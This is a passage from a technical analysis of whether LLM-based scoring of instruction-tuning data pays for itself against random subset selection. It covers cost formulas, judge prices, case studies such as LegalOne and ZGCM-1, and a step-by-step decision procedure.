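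The DEITA figures for the three smaller pools are probably too high. Diddee and Ippolito seem to have timed DEITA on a sample of Evol-Instruct and applied the same rate, five minutes per 1,000 pairs, to every pool. Training on 1,000 pairs took 8.1 minutes for Evol-Instruct and 2.3 for Alpaca, most likely because the Evol-Instruct pairs are longer. DEITA spends one of its five minutes filtering for diversity and four reading the text. If reading time falls in proportion to training time, scoring Alpaca would cost about $14.50.

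A rough compute estimate also suggests a lower figure. Ivison and colleagues use a standard rule that a model with N parameters needs about 6N operations per token for training and 2N for reading. If a scorer with M parameters reads each pair k times, and the developer trains for E passes, then

scoring compute / training compute ≈ 2Mk / 6NE = Mk / 3NE

DEITA runs each pair through a model up to three times, once for each score and once for the embedding. If the models are the same size and training takes three passes, scoring should take about a third of the compute of full training. The ratios in the table are higher, at 0.6 on Evol-Instruct and 2.2 on Alpaca.

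Other choices could raise the cost. The table excludes the cost of training DEITA's scorers because Diddee and Ippolito used the published ones. They also ran the scorer with vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, and scored 1,000 pairs in two minutes. Without vLLM, 1,000 pairs took 120 minutes, and at that speed the Alpaca job would have cost more than $800.

### When scoring pays for itself

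Let C be the cost of scoring the pool, F the cost of training on all of it once, p the share of pairs the developer keeps, and n the number of training runs. If training cost is proportional to the number of pairs, scoring pays for itself when

C < n · (1 − p) · F

The proportionality is realistic, since AlpaGasus cut the data and the training time by almost the same share.

At Diddee and Ippolito's prices, keeping 17.75% of Alpaca, as AlpaGasus did, saves 0.8225 × $15.60, or about $12.83 a run. AlpaGasus scoring costs 17 cents less than that, so it pays for itself after one run. DEITA scoring takes three runs to pay for itself, and Cherry scoring takes nine. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, LoRA took about half as long as full fine-tuning. Using it would halve the saving per run, so AlpaGasus scoring would need two runs and DEITA scoring six.

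Checking whether the filter worked costs more than the 17 cents, since training one random control of the same size costs $2.77. A comparison with tuned settings and repeated seeds, like the 27-run one outlined for choosing an evaluation, would cost about $75, nearly six times the price of the scoring. Paying a person for four days to grade 200 pairs would cost even more. For a pool as small as Alpaca, the API bill is a minor part of the decision.

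### Random selection saves the same amount

Training on a random subset of 9,229 pairs also saves $12.83 a run, with no scoring cost. Scoring is therefore worth its cost only if the filtered set produces a better model than a random subset of the same size.

A developer can judge whether the improvement is large enough by asking what else the money would buy. Training on Alpaca costs about $0.30 per 1,000 pairs, so the $12.66 spent on AlpaGasus scoring would pay for training on another 42,200. For the same total cost, a developer could train on about 51,400 randomly chosen pairs, nearly the entire pool. AlpaGasus beat a model trained on the full pool when GPT-4 compared their answers but lost to it on MMLU, so even at equal cost, the better choice depends on the test. Scoring is easier to justify if the developer reuses the scores, because the cost is then spread over several runs.

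Ivison and colleagues compared methods at equal compute and found that RDS+, which selects pairs similar to a target task, beat random selection only when the training set reached hundreds of thousands of pairs.

The money could also go towards better responses. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for generating and filtering training data, compares filtered with unfiltered data from generators of three sizes. It scores the models' answers by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Filtering raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539 with the smallest generator, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.573 to 0.576 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Switching from the smallest generator to the 8-billion-parameter one, without filtering, improved the score about three times as much as the best filter did. The comparison has no random control of equal size, and word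 overlap is a crude measure of quality, but the results fit the pattern that filters help less when the pool is cleaner.

### One million pairs at current prices

API prices have fallen so quickly that the table's AlpaGasus column is out of date. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20 a month later (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched in September at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

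Suppose the average pair has 400 tokens, the scoring prompt adds 100, and the judge writes only a 10-token score. For a million pairs, the judge reads 500 million tokens and writes 10 million. That job would have cost $560 with Luna in June and $55 by late September. At the rate Diddee and Ippolito paid per pair, it would cost about $240.

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), the report on an open model from Zhongguancun Academy, gives a training speed of 9,566 tokens per second per H100 GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, three passes over 400 million tokens would take about 35 GPU-hours, or $105 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Training on only 10,000 pairs would save $104 of that.

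The table adds two stronger judges, using the prices in Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. The last column gives the number of training runs needed to recover the cost of scoring when the judge writes no explanations.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Score only | With explanations (150 output tokens) | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $55 | $125 | 1 |
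| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,100 | $2,500 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4,400 | $10,000 | 43 |

The training estimate is probably low, because the ZGCM team measured that speed in pretraining, where long sequences keep the GPUs busy. Fine-tuning on short examples is usually less efficient. At Diddee and Ippolito's rates for A6000s, training on a million pairs would cost from $300 for data like Alpaca to $1,080 for data like Evol-Instruct. Sol would then break even after two to four runs.

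Several other things could change the result:

- **Batch processing.** OpenAI halves its input and output prices for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours, which suits scoring. Sol would then cost $550 and break even after six runs.
- **Model size.** The scoring bill stays the same whatever model the developer trains. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times the compute, so Sol at the batch price would pay for itself in the first run.
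- **Reasoning.** OpenAI's enterprise rate card warns that higher reasoning effort can raise the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. Another 1,000 output tokens of reasoning per pair would raise Sol's bill from $1,100 to about $11,100.

Longer pairs cost more both to train on and to score, so their length has a limited effect on the comparison. With the same speed and rent, training on a million tokens once costs about nine cents, and having Luna read them costs ten. If the developer makes three or more training passes, a cheap judge that removes most of the pool will nearly always recover its cost.

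Luna's scores may not be good enough to use. Its price doesn't indicate its accuracy, and the main tests of AlpaGasus, DEITA and DS² used older judges. A developer who has more trust in Sol, the stronger model, could have Luna score all one million pairs for $55 and Sol rescore the 100,000 nearest the cutoff for $110.

Running a small model locally may cost even less. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested probing classifiers, which predict a quality score from a small language model's internal activations. Llama-2-7B-Chat performed about as well when trained on data ranked by these classifiers as on data ranked by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Both rankings generally beat random selection, though a random subset sometimes did as well at intermediate training set sizes.

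### How developers use the scores now

Recent reports describe using scores to filter out poor examples, often after simple rules have removed the obvious failures. This is less ambitious than using scores to pick the best few thousand pairs from a large pool.

*LegalOne* (2026) presents a family of models for legal reasoning. Their developers first discarded truncated responses, duplicates and answers that mixed too much English into Chinese. A language model then scored each example's prompt, reasoning and answer together from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether the reasoning was legally sound and how well the example would teach it. The developers dropped any example that scored below 7 on even one quality. After they added general-purpose data, the final set had 500,000 examples.

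A rule like this makes every quality a requirement. DEITA multiplies its scores, so an excellent instruction can partly compensate for a mediocre answer, but LegalOne's filter rejects an example with an overall score of 6 even if it gets a 10 for reasoning. However, each added score makes the judge more likely to reject a good example by mistake. If each score wrongly fell below 7 for 5% of good examples, and these errors were independent, four scores would remove about 19% of the good examples.

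The judge in *FineInstructions*, which uses a cutoff of 4 out of 5, also filters out machine-written instructions with badly filled templates and answers that the source document doesn't support. A judge should find these definite faults more reliably than it can tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

The ZGCM team calibrated a model against human labels, then used it to grade fine-tuning examples for educational value, sound logic, coherent reasoning, factual consistency and safety. Fixed rules converted the grades into quality tiers. The team prioritised the top tier, sent borderline examples for further checks and discarded the worst. This removed about half of the candidates, though the training set still had 4.9 million examples.

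Unlike many developers, the team published a test of its filter. Removing about half the pool raised the average over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83, which the team presents as evidence that quality matters more than volume. The gain depends on one benchmark, BBH, which rose by 10.10 points. The six scores together rose by only 6.30, so the other five fell by an average of 0.76. The team compared three strengths of filtering but didn't train on a random half of the pool, so the BBH gain may not come from the grades at all.

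We can't tell from these few projects what most developers do, and the ZGCM report complains that the makers of most competitive models keep their filtering recipes private. But the experiments best support using the scores to remove the worst examples.

### A decision procedure

1. Remove duplicates, empty responses and truncated examples with simple rules.
2. Draw three random subsets at the planned budget and train a model on each. If these models are good enough for the job, stop here.
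3. Read 100 random pairs from the pool. If nearly all are sound, a filter has little to remove, and the money is better spent on more training or better responses.
4. If examples of the target task are available, try selecting by similarity to them before paying for general quality scores.
5. Otherwise, score 2,000 random pairs with a cheap judge and a stronger one, which would cost about $0.11 with Luna and $2.20 with Sol. Have someone grade a sample without seeing the scores, and choose the cheapest judge that agrees well with the human grades.
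6. Score the pool, drop the lowest-scoring group and draw the budget at random from what remains. Train on this set, and on the longest responses, with as many runs as the random control had.
7. Keep the filter if its lead over the random control is clearly larger than the differences between runs, and if a larger random set bought with the scoring money doesn't do as well. If it fails either test, train on a random subset, or on the full pool if that is affordable and gives a better model.
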